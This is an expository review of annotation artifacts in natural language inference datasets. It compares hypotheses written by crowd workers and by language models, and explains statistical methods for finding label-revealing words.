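In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) asked whether language models would leave the same kind of clues as people. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70b, Mistral 7b and PaLM 2 SNLI's instructions, including the example with the dogs, and added only a request for a fixed output format, illustrated with the same example. Each model wrote one true, one possibly true and one false caption for each premise in the development set and in a third of the training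 set. This gave 133,629 training pairs and 6,525 evaluation pairs per model, and Proebsting and Poliak cut SNLI down to match.

For the premise "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", the SNLI worker wrote a contradiction in which the women are in a living room. GPT-4 wrote "Two women are swimming in a pool" as its contradiction and "People are outdoors" as its entailment.

Before training any classifier, Proebsting and Poliak checked the labels of 300 pairs from each dataset by hand. They agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, 92.7% of SNLI's, 89.7% of Llama's and 83.7% of Mistral's. They dropped PaLM 2 because they agreed with only 77.0% of its labels. Agreement was lowest on entailments in every dataset, at 73% for Llama and 70% for Mistral. Captions may also be easier than other text to write correctly labeled hypotheses for. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), GPT-4 wrote hypotheses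 for mathematical sentences, and when it labeled the pairs later, it marked 41.4% of its own neutral pairs as entailments.

The models had probably seen SNLI during training, so they might have repeated its hypotheses from memory. To test this, Proebsting and Poliak compared each generated hypothesis with the SNLI hypothesis for the same premise and label. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The averages were between 0.19 and 0.22, too low for copying. The models could still have paraphrased SNLI, but in the longer 2025 version of the study, Proebsting and Poliak report that a manual review of thousands of examples suggested the content was different.

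They then trained naive Bayes and BERT on the hypotheses from each source. They trained BERT for one pass through the training data, using default settings without tuning.

| Source of the hypotheses | Naive Bayes | BERT | Share of BERT's gain over chance | Reduction in errors with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | 0.64 | 0.72 | 79% | 22% |
| Mistral | 0.80 | 0.86 | 89% | 30% |
| Llama | 0.85 | 0.91 | 90% | 40% |
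| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 94% | 50% |

On all three model-written datasets, BERT's accuracy is slightly higher than the rate at which Proebsting and Poliak agreed with the labels (86% against 83.7% for Mistral, for example), though the differences are within sampling error because only 300 pairs per dataset were checked by hand. BERT did not see the premise, while the two researchers read both sentences. When Mistral writes a faulty entailment, the sentence still resembles its other entailments. The classifiers therefore predict which caption the model was asked to write, whether or not the label is correct.

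### How to read the gap

The last two columns of the table follow from the accuracies. With chance at one third, the share of BERT's gain that naive Bayes recovers is:

(naive Bayes accuracy − 1/3) / (BERT accuracy − 1/3)

Naive Bayes achieves 79% of the neural model's gain over chance on SNLI (0.307 / 0.387) and 94% on GPT-4's data (0.587 / 0.627). Because the published accuracies have only two decimals, the true share could be anywhere from 77% to 82% for SNLI and from 92% to 95% for GPT-4's data.

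Comparing error rates gives a different impression. On SNLI, BERT cuts the error rate from 36% to 28%, a reduction of less than a quarter. On GPT-4's data, it cuts the rate by half, from 8% to 4%. Naive Bayes is closest to BERT on GPT-4's data when measured by how much of the label single words reveal, but furthest behind when measured by the share of its mistakes that a better classifier could avoid. The first measure matters more when judging a dataset, but readers can work out both if a report gives both models' accuracies.

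Sampling error cannot explain the gaps between the two classifiers, which are 8 points on SNLI and 4 on GPT-4's data. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n examples is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.006 for naive Bayes on SNLI. This gives a 95% margin of about 1.2 points for that score and about 1.6 points for the difference between the classifiers. Because the three hypotheses for one premise are not fully independent, we can also count each premise as a single observation. This would widen the margin for the difference to 2.8 points on SNLI and 1.4 on GPT-4's data, still well below the gaps. These margins do not cover the choice of network or how it was trained, and ELECTRA-Small's 61.6% shows how much that can matter.

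Naive Bayes and BERT may succeed on different examples, so a share of 79% does not mean that BERT bases 79% of its decisions on single words. With accuracies of 0.64 and 0.72, both classifiers could be right on as few as 36% of the pairs. Comparing their predictions pair by pair would give the actual overlap.

A small gap between naive Bayes and a neural model also doesn't prove that a dataset is flawed. In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) sorted news articles into four topics with a version of naive Bayes that uses words and word pairs. It scored 89.1%. DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, scored 90.6% after training on the same articles, so naive Bayes achieved about 98% of DistilBERT's gain over chance. That share is higher than on any of the NLI datasets, but it doesn't indicate a flaw, because an article's words are supposed to reveal its topic. The NLI scores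 are suspicious because both classifiers score far above chance, which is one third, without seeing the premise.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Proebsting and Poliak also tested every classifier on the hypotheses from the other sources. Each cell gives the accuracy of naive Bayes first and BERT second.

| Training data | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
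|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| Llama | 0.49 / 0.58 | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.81 |
| Mistral | 0.45 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.64 / 0.72 |
| GPT-4 | 0.51 / 0.65 | 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.92 / 0.96 |

A naive Bayes classifier trained on human-written hypotheses labels 82% of GPT-4's hypotheses correctly, but only 64% of new human-written ones. Proebsting and Poliak take this as a sign that GPT-4's artifacts may resemble SNLI's. Resemblance alone would not explain the higher accuracy on GPT-4's hypotheses, so GPT-4 must also use the shared cues more consistently. SNLI's thousands of workers wrote false captions in many different ways, while GPT-4 relied repeatedly on a few of those ways.

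The result in the reverse direction fits this explanation. Naive Bayes trained on GPT-4's hypotheses scores only 0.51 on SNLI, presumably because it has learned a narrow set of cues and many human hypotheses contain none of them. Still, every score in the table is well above the one third expected from guessing, so each source shares some cues with every other.

The table shows that an existing SNLI classifier can serve as a quick first test of new NLI data, though a mediocre score doesn't rule out give-away words. The SNLI-trained naive Bayes reached only 0.64 on Mistral's hypotheses, but training on Mistral's own data raised that to 0.80.

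### What BERT may add

Part of the gap may be unrelated to language. Naive Bayes can count the same evidence twice, and logistic regression, which avoids this, might do better with the same words. Proebsting and Poliak did not run logistic regression, so it is unknown how much of the eight-point gap on SNLI it would have closed.

Phrases probably account for some of the rest. Román Jaimes counted word pairs in SNLI's training hypotheses and found "at home" 1,848 times, 93% of them in contradictions. "Home" alone must be a weaker clue, because it is missing from Proebsting and Poliak's list of the ten most frequent contradiction give-aways for SNLI, even though it is common enough to be on it. Naive Bayes has to score "at" and "home" separately, whereas BERT can learn the combination.

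BERT can also use a sentence's length. Gururangan and colleagues found that about half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer are entailments. Workers often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a detail to the caption and entailments by leaving one out.

Pretraining may help BERT with words that are rare or missing in the training data. If it has learned that "sleeping" points to contradiction, it can treat "snoozing" similarly, while naive Bayes ignores words that weren't in its training data. This advantage should be greatest when the training and test data come from different sources. BERT does lead by 16 points when trained on Mistral and tested on Llama, and by 14 points when trained on GPT-4 and tested on SNLI. But when classifiers trained on other sources are tested on Mistral's hypotheses, BERT leads by at most one point,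 and in one case it trails by a point. Word similarity therefore explains at most part of BERT's lead.

A practical way to separate these effects is to add them one at a time on the same data. Comparing naive Bayes with logistic regression on single words shows how much accuracy naive Bayes loses by counting evidence twice. Adding word pairs then shows how much short phrases help, and any further gain from BERT must come from something else.

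### Limits of the study and newer models

Proebsting and Poliak used a single prompt, and they note that small changes in wording can alter a model's output considerably. They also left the output unfiltered, while most makers of such datasets remove poor or repetitive examples. Each request covered one caption, so the models had no record of what they had already written and, unlike SNLI's workers, could not follow the advice not to reuse a sentence. The naive Bayes scores of 0.80 to 0.92 therefore apply to raw output from three 2023 models and are not an estimate for a carefully edited dataset.

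Talman and Chatzikyriakidis come closest to a replication with newer models. They took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick write a hypothesis for each label. One set of prompts used MultiNLI's instructions with examples from its training data. Another set prohibited the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the pairs without knowing the intended label, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only the pairs on which the volunteers agreed with that label.

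A classifier using single words and word pairs, trained on MultiNLI's human hypotheses, scored 65.5% on the 168 new pairs in MultiNLI's style, compared with 54.3% on MultiNLI. As with GPT-4, the classifier surprisingly did better on model-written text than on the kind of text it was trained on. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about seven points, but even the lower end of that range is above 54.3%. Selection may have contributed to the higher score, because pairs with obvious labels were more likely to be kept.

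On the 148 pairs without the usual cues, the classifier scored 41.9%, with a margin of error of about eight points. Instructions can evidently remove most of the cues that MultiNLI's writers left. The instructions may also have introduced other cues that a classifier trained on human text would miss. Finding those would require training on the new hypotheses, and 148 are far too few. When Proebsting and Poliak trained naive Bayes on GPT-4's data, its accuracy on that data rose from 0.82 to 0.92.

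Some recent checks prompt a language model with only the hypothesis instead of training a model. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, appears to do this. Without the premise, two instruction-tuned models with 27 billion parameters had F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) between 21% and 29%. Random guessing would give 33%, so *SEA-NLI* concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts.

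That conclusion is too strong if the models had no training on the hypotheses. A prompted model has had no chance to learn which words go with which label in this dataset. Without a premise, it may also answer "neutral" almost every time, which would produce an average F1 of about 17% on balanced data whatever clues the hypotheses contain. Similarly, when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all nouns from the input, one model gave the same answer to at least 96% of the MultiNLI pairs.

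They corrected for the models' preferences for particular answers by subtracting each answer's average score before choosing the highest. With this correction, the language model OLMo 3 32B kept 39% of its above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI when the premise was removed, for an accuracy of about 55%, almost the same as their trained word classifier. Muse Glimmer 30B kept only 17%. A low score from a prompted model may therefore reflect the model more than the dataset, and training naive Bayes on the hypotheses takes seconds.

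## Finding the give-away words and counting how many are needed

To find the words behind a high naive Bayes score, one ranks every word in the training data. A word can matter because it points strongly to one label or because it occurs often. The usual ranking measures weigh strength and frequency very differently, so each can put misleading words at the top.

### Ranking words by their label share

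The simplest measure is p(l|w), the share of a word's occurrences that carry label l. Ranking by p(l|w) alone puts rare words first, since a word that occurs only once has p(l|w) = 1 for its label. Poliak and colleagues therefore listed only words with at least five occurrences. They sorted the list by frequency, which they thought was a better guide to a word's effect on accuracy. Proebsting and Poliak dropped every word with p(l|w) below 0.8 and sorted the rest by frequency.

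A minimum of five occurrences is low for a large vocabulary. If a word occurs five times and is unrelated to the label, the chance that all five occurrences fall under the same one of three equally common labels is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or about 1.2%. Among 5,000 such words, about 60 would look like perfect clues by chance. The SNLI list from Poliak and colleagues includes "opposing", which occurs five times, always in entailments.

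The cut-off of 0.8 causes the opposite mistake by dropping a common phrase that reveals many labels. Román Jaimes found "is sitting" 8,039 times in SNLI's training hypotheses, with 59% of the occurrences in contradictions, about 2,060 more than the one third expected by chance. "Is sleeping" occurs 3,737 times, with 86% in contradictions, about 1,970 more than expected. The two phrases reveal the label of about the same number of extra sentences, but the cut-off keeps only "is sleeping".

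Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares p(l|w) with the overall share of the label:

PMI(w, l) = log [p(w, l) / (p(w) × p(l))] = log [p(l|w) / p(l)]

PMI is zero for a word unrelated to the label and positive for a word that occurs with the label more often than expected. If the labels are equally common, p(l) is the same for all of them, so PMI ranks words in the same order as p(l|w) and has the same weakness with rare words.

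Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by adding 100 to the raw counts before computing PMI. With three equally common labels, the smoothed p(l|w) then exceeds one third by:

(count(w, l) − count(w)/3) / (count(w) + 300)

The numerator is how many more times the word occurs under label l than expected by chance. For words with far fewer than 300 occurrences, the denominator hardly varies, so the ranking follows this excess. For words with thousands of occurrences, the smoothing makes little difference and the ranking follows p(l|w).

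A smoothing constant of 100 suits a dataset as large as SNLI. In a benchmark with a few hundred examples, a word might occur 20 times, always under the same label. Its smoothed share would be only 120/320, or 0.375, so the word would look harmless. Anyone using the method on a small dataset should choose a smaller constant, or at least not take a low PMI as a sign that a word is uninformative.

### Ranking words by statistical tests

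The chi-squared statistic compares how often a word occurs under each label with how often it would occur if it were unrelated to the labels:

χ²(w) = Σ over l of (count(w, l) − count(w) × p(l))² / (count(w) × p(l))

Rare words no longer dominate, because χ² grows with the number of occurrences. However, χ² does not show which label a word points to, or whether it points to a single label. For example, a word that occurs equally often in entailments and neutral hypotheses but never in contradictions gets the same χ² as an equally frequent word with two thirds of its occurrences under one label and a sixth under each of the others. The first word is useful to a classifier but is not a give-away word, so it is worth looking up p(l|w) for every word on a chi-squared list.

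Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, test one label at a time. Their starting point is that no single word should carry information about the label in a language understanding task. They compute:

z = (p(l|w) − p0) / √(p0 × (1 − p0) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, and p0 is the value p(l|w) would have for an uninformative word, set at one third for SNLI. z is the distance between p(l|w) and p0 in standard errors. If the other two labels share the remaining occurrences equally, χ² is the square of z.

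SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so some will have a high z by chance. Gardner and colleagues use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Their level of 0.01 becomes 0.01/28,000, so a word needs a z of about 5 to pass. A word with 100 occurrences then needs a p(l|w) of at least 0.57, but one with 10,000 needs only 0.36. A word with fewer than 13 occurrences cannot pass.

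A word's z grows with the square root of n as well as with the strength of its preference for a label, so a very common word can have a high z with only a slight preference. The most likely mistake is to treat z as a measure of that strength alone. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest z for neutral, and "there" has the highest for entailment. Gardner and colleagues see the inclusion of such common words as an advantage, because a list sorted by PMI would miss them.

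Sentence length can also distort z. Setting p0 to one third assumes that each label accounts for a third of all words, but SNLI's neutral hypotheses tend to be longer than the others. If the neutral hypotheses contained 37% of the words, a word with no preference for any label would have p(neutral|w) = 0.37. With 10,000 occurrences, its z would be 7.8, well above the threshold. Using each label's share of all words as p0 avoids this error.

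### Local mutual information

Fact-checking datasets have the same problem as NLI datasets. In FEVER, each claim has a label that depends on whether the evidence supports it, refutes it or does not settle the matter. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on the claims without the evidence, and it reached 61.7% accuracy against a majority baseline of 33.3%. To find the responsible word pairs, they used local mutual information (LMI), which multiplies PMI by the frequency with which the word and the label occur together:

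LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log [p(l|w) / p(l)]

The top pair for refuted claims was "did not", with p(l|w) = 0.83, followed by "yet to", with 0.90. Most of the top ten were negative expressions like these. But "to be", with 0.50, ranked above "unable to", with 0.88, because "to be" was more common.

On SNLI, frequency distorts the LMI ranking much more. Román Jaimes ranked word pairs for contradiction and found "in the" at the top, with 33,127 occurrences and p(l|w) = 0.42. "Nobody is" came sixth, although all of its 1,784 occurrences are in contradictions. "Man is" was also in the top 15, with p(l|w) = 0.36. *AmbiFC* (2021), a fact-checking dataset with claims based on real questions, also reports that some pairs have a high LMI only because they are frequent.

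To reduce the effect of frequency, Román Jaimes replaced p(w, l) with the logarithm of count(w, l). This moved "nobody is" to first place and "is sleeping" to second. "In the" and "is sitting" dropped out of the top 15, even though "is sitting" has 2,060 extra contradictions. The logarithmic version is good for finding phrases that almost guarantee a label, but it is less suitable for explaining a classifier's accuracy, since common phrases that are only moderately skewed can contribute just as much.

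It helps to compute any of these measures on held-out data as well. *Fool Me Twice* (2021), which introduced an entailment dataset collected through a game, compared the top LMI pairs in training and development data. In FEVER, pairs such as "is only" and "only a" ranked highly in both. In the game's data, no give-away pair appeared in both lists, which suggests that the top pairs were there by chance.

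Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models*, built this comparison into a single score. They measure how unevenly a word's occurrences are spread over the labels in the training data, then divide by e^JSD, where JSD (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much the word's label distribution differs between training and test data. The top words were "sleeping", "no", "because", "friend" and "movie" for SNLI, and "never", "no", "nothing", "any" and "anything" for MultiNLI. The score penalizes differences between training and test data only mildly. A word that occurs only in contradictions in the training data and only in entailments in the test data would keep more than a third of its score, so it is better to look at the two distributions separately.

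### How the rankings disagree

The following table applies the measures to three words from Proebsting and Poliak's SNLI sample and a hypothetical fourth word. "Humans" points to entailment and the others to contradiction. The values are calculated with natural logarithms, assuming that each label accounts for a third of the words. They omit LMI's constant divisor, which does not affect the ranking.

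| Word | Occurrences | p(l\|w) | PMI | PMI, add-100 | z | LMI | LMI, log frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 128 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.44 | 15 | 127 | 5.0 |
| Nobody | 592 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 0.78 | 31 | 565 | 6.5 |
| sleeping | 1,747 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 45 | 1,356 | 6.7 |
| Hypothetical word | 100,000 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 45 | 7,293 | 1.9 |

"Humans" scores higher than "sleeping" on p(l|w) and PMI, but its z is only a third as high. The hypothetical word has the same z as "sleeping", although 60% of its occurrences are not in contradictions. Its LMI is more than five times that of "sleeping", but it ranks last on the logarithmic version.

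Published lists of SNLI's give-away words differ for the same reason. Gururangan and colleagues' top five entailment words by smoothed PMI are "outdoors", "least", "instrument", "outside" and "animal". Of these, only "least" is among the ten entailment words that Proebsting and Poliak list. "Outdoors" and "outside" are common in SNLI, so they are probably missing from the second list because their p(l|w) is below 0.8.

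A sensible procedure is to use z with a Bonferroni correction to discard words whose skew may be due to chance, and then report the number of occurrences and p(l|w) for each remaining word. If the labels are balanced, readers can calculate all the other measures in the table from these two numbers.

### Measures for multiple-choice questions

In a multiple-choice benchmark, a word can occur in the right answer, in a wrong answer or in both. If it occurs in every option, it does not help to choose between them, however often it appears in right answers. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, defined three measures for a task with two options, in which a model has to pick the statement that links a reason to a claim:

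- **Applicability** is the number of questions in which the word occurs in one option but not the other.
- **Productivity** is the share of these questions in which the option containing the word is correct.
- **Coverage** is applicability divided by the total number of questions.

The strongest single word was "not", with a productivity of 0.61 and a coverage of 0.64 across the whole dataset. A rule that picks the option with "not", and chooses at random when the word does not separate the options, would be right 57% of the time (0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5). In the test set alone, the productivity of "not" was 0.52, and the same rule would be right only 51.5% of the time.

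More generally, a rule based on one word improves on guessing by:

coverage × (productivity − 1/m)

where m is the number of options. Sorting by coverage alone mostly brings up function words with little effect. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) applied the measures to 500 questions from COPA, a benchmark in which a model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. "A" had the highest coverage, with 106 applicable questions and a productivity of 57.5%, so a rule based on it would gain 1.6 percentage points. "The" had a productivity of only 38.8% on 85 questions. That makes it a slightly better clue than "a", because picking the option without "the" would gain 1.9 points.

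With so few questions, chance could explain both figures. The standard error for 106 questions is 4.9 points, so a productivity of 57.5% is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%. None of the five words with the highest coverage would be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. COPA's answer options contain some signal, since the neural model RoBERTa chose correctly 59.6% of the time after training on the options alone. But we can't tell from these counts which words are responsible.

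### The words people and language models use

The next table shows Proebsting and Poliak's five most frequent give-away words for each source and label, with how many times each occurs in 133,629 training hypotheses. All have p(l|w) of at least 0.8.

| Source | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | Humans (128), least (78), activity (47), multiple (37), interacting (34) | tall (418), sad (322), first (298), owner (284), birthday (227) | sleeping (1,747), Nobody (592), asleep (523), couch (477), naked (248) |
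| Llama | person (22,264), People (7,059), standing (4,359), outdoors (2,390), engaging (1,689) | Someone (4,092), trying (3,023), going (1,604), break (1,339), fun (1,165) | celebrity (2,359), actually (2,075), cat (1,973), Everyone (1,913), adult (1,782) |
| Mistral | There (16,707), outdoors (1,055), three (720), four (335), urban (318) | be (5,154), trying (4,875), may (3,815), having (2,039), going (1,877) | The (38,491), sitting (14,564), bench (8,545), not (8,068), subject (3,672) |
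| GPT-4 | person (11,764), outdoors (8,182), individual (4,569), individuals (3,878), There (3,794) | to (7,087), for (5,791), his (5,042), friends (3,439), enjoying (2,073) | swimming (16,281), pool (14,638), reading (3,492), book (3,048), sleeping (2,326) |

People and language models mostly leave these words behind through the same few writing habits.

**Entailment.** The easiest way to write a sentence that must be true is to make the caption less specific. Gururangan and colleagues describe workers replacing "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" and "beach" with "outdoors". Workers also removed people's gender and made numbers vaguer. For a caption about a woman talking to two men on a loading dock, one worker wrote that there were "at least three people" there. Sentences like this make "least" a give-away word. The language models also generalise, using "person", "individual"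 and "outdoors".

Annotators also write hypotheses by deleting part of the caption. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses. This pattern does not depend on particular words, and a hypothesis-only model cannot detect it because it is not given the premise.

For a neutral hypothesis, the writer needs something plausible that the caption does not settle. Workers added descriptions ("tall", "sad"), rankings ("first", "favorite"), relationships ("owner"), and reasons or purposes. In one neutral hypothesis, the woman selling bamboo sticks on the loading dock does so "to help provide for her family". Román Jaimes found "going to", "waiting for" and "practicing for" among SNLI's neutral word pairs. Purpose phrases probably explain why "to" and "for" have the highest z for neutral in SNLI. The pattern is very consistent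 in GPT-4's hypotheses, where "to" has p(l|w) = 0.85 for neutral and "for" has 0.89.

Mistral also often put uncertainty into the caption itself, apparently because it took the request for a caption that "might be true" literally. In its data, "may" and "could" both have p(l|w) = 0.98 for neutral. Neither word is among the ten most frequent neutral give-aways in any of the other sources.

**Contradiction.** Workers either denied what the caption described or replaced the activity with an incompatible one. Of the ten contradiction words that Poliak and colleagues list for SNLI, three are about sleep ("sleeping", "asleep", "sleeps") and four are about the absence of people or things ("Nobody", "alone", "no", "empty"). "Naked" contradicts any description of clothing, and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that cats are so common in contradictions because many of the photographs show dogs.

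The give-away words differ between language models. GPT-4 often writes about people swimming, Mistral about people sitting on a bench, and Llama about celebrities signing autographs. GPT-4 relies so heavily on changing the activity that "no", "not" and "nobody" are all missing from its ten most frequent contradiction words.

**Copying the example.** The instructions' example with the dogs had three captions: "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). Gururangan and colleagues suggest that it primed SNLI's workers to generalise, mention the scenery and add purposes. The language models also copied its wording. "Catch" is a neutral give-away for Llama, with p(l|w) = 0.95, and "There" is an entailment give-away for Mistral and GPT-4. For Mistral, "The", "sitting" and "couch" point to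 contradiction. Proebsting and Poliak also trace Llama's "Someone" to the prompt, but the prompt contains only "Some".

Mistral's hypotheses follow the example most closely. There are 133,629 of them, 44,543 per label. "The" occurs 38,491 times, 81% of them in contradictions, so about 70% of Mistral's contradictions contain a capitalised "The", normally as their first word. "There" appears in about 37% of its entailments. A rule that labels a hypothesis "contradiction" if it contains "The" and "entailment" otherwise would be right more than half the time.

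If these words appear because people write hypotheses to fit a given label, they should be rarer in datasets whose hypotheses were produced another way. MPE, whose hypotheses are simplified photo captions, fits this. In the list by Poliak and colleagues, no MPE word with more than ten occurrences has p(l|w) above 0.67, whereas "sleeping" in their SNLI list has 108 occurrences and p(l|w) = 0.88.

### How many words a classifier needs

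Proebsting and Poliak used chi-squared to select the most informative words in each training set. They then trained naive Bayes on only those words, from one up to 50, and tested it on the evaluation hypotheses from the same source. With ten words, the classifiers for all three language models scored above 60%, while the SNLI classifier barely beat the majority baseline of about one third.

The difference is mostly due to coverage, the share of contradictions that contain the word. "Swimming" occurs 16,281 times in GPT-4's hypotheses, 92% of them in contradictions, which comes to about 14,980 contradictions, or 34% of the total. "Sleeping", SNLI's most frequent give-away word, appears in about 1,470 contradictions, or 3.3%. Gururangan and colleagues found it in 3.2% of contradictions in SNLI's full training set, so the smaller sample is not misleading here.

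The formula for multiple-choice questions also works for these words, with p(l|w) as the productivity and one third as the chance level. "Swimming" occurs in about 12.2% of GPT-4's hypotheses, so a rule based on it improves on guessing by 0.122 × (0.92 − 0.33), or 7.1 percentage points. A rule based on "sleeping" improves on guessing by 0.7 points in SNLI. The two words are almost equally reliable, but "swimming" occurs nine times as often.

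GPT-4's hypotheses also contain frequent give-away words for the other labels. "Person" appears in about 22% of its entailments and "outdoors" in about 18%, while "to" appears in up to 14% of its neutral hypotheses. Chi-squared scores each word separately, so it cannot detect that "pool" adds little once "swimming" is included. A different set of ten words might therefore score even higher.

By the same calculation, the best-known give-away words explain little of naive Bayes's success on SNLI. Proebsting and Poliak list thirty SNLI words, ten per label. Together they occur 7,195 times, so they appear in at most 5.4% of the hypotheses. Using all thirty would add about 2.8 points to chance accuracy. Naive Bayes with the full vocabulary scores 0.64, about 31 points above chance, so most of its success must come from many weaker or rarer words, and deleting every sentence with a listed word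 would hardly change the score.

The small word sets also work across sources. Each 50-word classifier trained on one language model's hypotheses beat random guessing on the other two models' hypotheses. The 50-word SNLI classifier did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on SNLI's own, as the full version had.

Repeating this experiment with multinomial naive Bayes requires care with the denominator of p(w|l), which should be the number of all words under label l. Many programs will count only the selected words. Suppose the words selected from SNLI are "sleeping" and "Nobody", and their occurrences outside contradictions are split equally between entailment and neutral. "Sleeping" then makes up 73% of the selected words in contradictions but 87% of those in entailments, because "Nobody" is even rarer there. The classifier would therefore treat "sleeping" as evidence against contradiction.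 With only one selected word, p(w|l) = 1 for every label, so the word has no effect. Dividing by the count of all words under the label or using the Bernoulli version solves the problem. If Proebsting and Poliak's program counted only the selected words, this may have lowered some of their scores, including the one for SNLI.

Coverage can also be measured without training a classifier. Poliak and colleagues plotted how many sentences contain at least one word with p(l|w) above a given threshold. For SNLI, the number falls gradually as the threshold rises from one third. For DPR, which has two labels, it drops sharply just above one half, so few sentences contain a strongly skewed word. Such a plot needs a minimum word frequency, or p(l|w) values from separate data. Otherwise, any unusual name or misspelling counts as a give-away word.

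## Deciding whether a predictive word is an artifact or a legitimate clue

A list of give-away words shows which words predict the labels, but not whether they should. Most people would call the link between "sleeping" and contradiction in SNLI an artifact, but consider "amazing" a sensible clue that a film review is positive. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line, and some argue that a test of language understanding should not reward relying on either word.

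### The case against every single word

Gardner and colleagues hold that in a language understanding task, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature carries information about the label. With m equally common labels, the probability of label l given word w, p(l|w), is then 1/m for every word and label. The name refers to the competence of fluent speakers, who can understand almost any well-formed sentence in their language.

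For NLI, few people would object to calling a predictive word an artifact, since the label is supposed to depend on two sentences. The case is harder to make for sentiment analysis. Gardner and colleagues accept that a film review containing "amazing" is more likely to be positive than negative, which they attribute to how often people use the word in favourable reviews. A fluent reader knows that "amazing" can also occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and would not judge a review by that word alone.

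Using the correlation between "amazing" and positive reviews makes sense when the aim is to sort reviews accurately. But a benchmark on which a machine can raise its score by counting "amazing" is a poor test of whether it understands how sentences express opinions. This objection is about what a test should contain, so it holds even if "amazing" is an excellent predictor.

### How selective writing skews a word

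Gardner and colleagues also model how a dataset departs from this ideal. Suppose someone draws examples, each labeled positive or negative, from a collection in which every word is balanced. Whenever a negative example contains a certain word, such as "amazing", they discard the example with probability r and draw again.

Let f be the share of examples in the original collection that contain the word. Half of them, f/2, are positive, and all of these stay in. Of the negative half, only (1 − r) × f/2 stay in. Every new draw comes from the same process, so redrawing scales up both amounts by the same factor. The positive share of the word's occurrences is then:

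p = (f/2) / (f/2 + (1 − r) × f/2) = 1/(2 − r)

Since the word's frequency f cancels out, the skew is the same for rare and common words. If 1,000 examples contain "amazing", 500 positive and 500 negative, discarding half of the negative ones (r = 0.5) leaves 250. The positive share p is then 500/750, or about 0.67. With no discarding, p is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as r does.

With three labels, and the same r for the other two, the formula becomes 1/(3 − 2r). The value of 0.84 for "sleeping" in SNLI corresponds to an r of about 0.9. SNLI's workers obviously did not write and then discard nine out of ten entailments and neutral hypotheses about people sleeping. Gardner and colleagues offer the model only as an approximation of the outcome and make no claim about how writers think.

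Collecting more data in the same way does not bring p back to 0.5. If n examples contain the word, the observed share has a standard error of √(1 − r) / ((2 − r) × √n), so a larger n brings the share closer to the biased value, 1/(2 − r).

With more data, the z-test also flags smaller biases. With r = 0.1, p is 0.526, which is about half a standard error above 0.5 for a word that occurs 100 times, but more than five standard errors above it for a word that occurs 10,000 times. In a random sample of 24% of SNLI's training data, Gardner and colleagues found far fewer words above the threshold than in the full set. The words flagged in the full set need not be more skewed, because the test can detect weaker skews in a larger sample. Counting the "artifacts" found by this test is therefore not a fair way to compare datasets of different sizes.

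Recruiting more writers helps if their habits differ, because one writer's skew can cancel out another's. It does not remove habits that the writers share, such as those SNLI's workers picked up from the example about dogs.

### Naive Bayes on a competency problem

In a true competency problem with m labels, every value of p(l|w) that naive Bayes multiplies is 1/m. Apart from noise in the training counts, every label then gets the same product, and the expected accuracy is 1/m. If the labels are balanced, a score clearly above chance shows that the dataset is not a competency problem.

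A dataset can contain artifacts even when no single word predicts the label, because the cues can lie in combinations of words. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example with four training texts. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once under each label, so naive Bayes on single words cannot choose a label for any of the texts. A model that memorises word pairs gets all four right without learning what "not" does. It would label "not very good" as positive, because the text contains "very good".

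A simple classifier can also miss weak single-word cues. *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (2023) points out that such a classifier detects only the dominant spurious features, while a model such as BERT can learn thousands of them.

### Correlation without dependence, and the reverse

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that correlation alone cannot show whether a word is a problem. He uses a small invented grammar in which each sentence has a noun phrase, a verb phrase and an adjective, as in "The pizza is delicious". The sentiment depends on whether the verb phrase contains a negation and whether the adjective is positive or negative, but not on the noun phrase.

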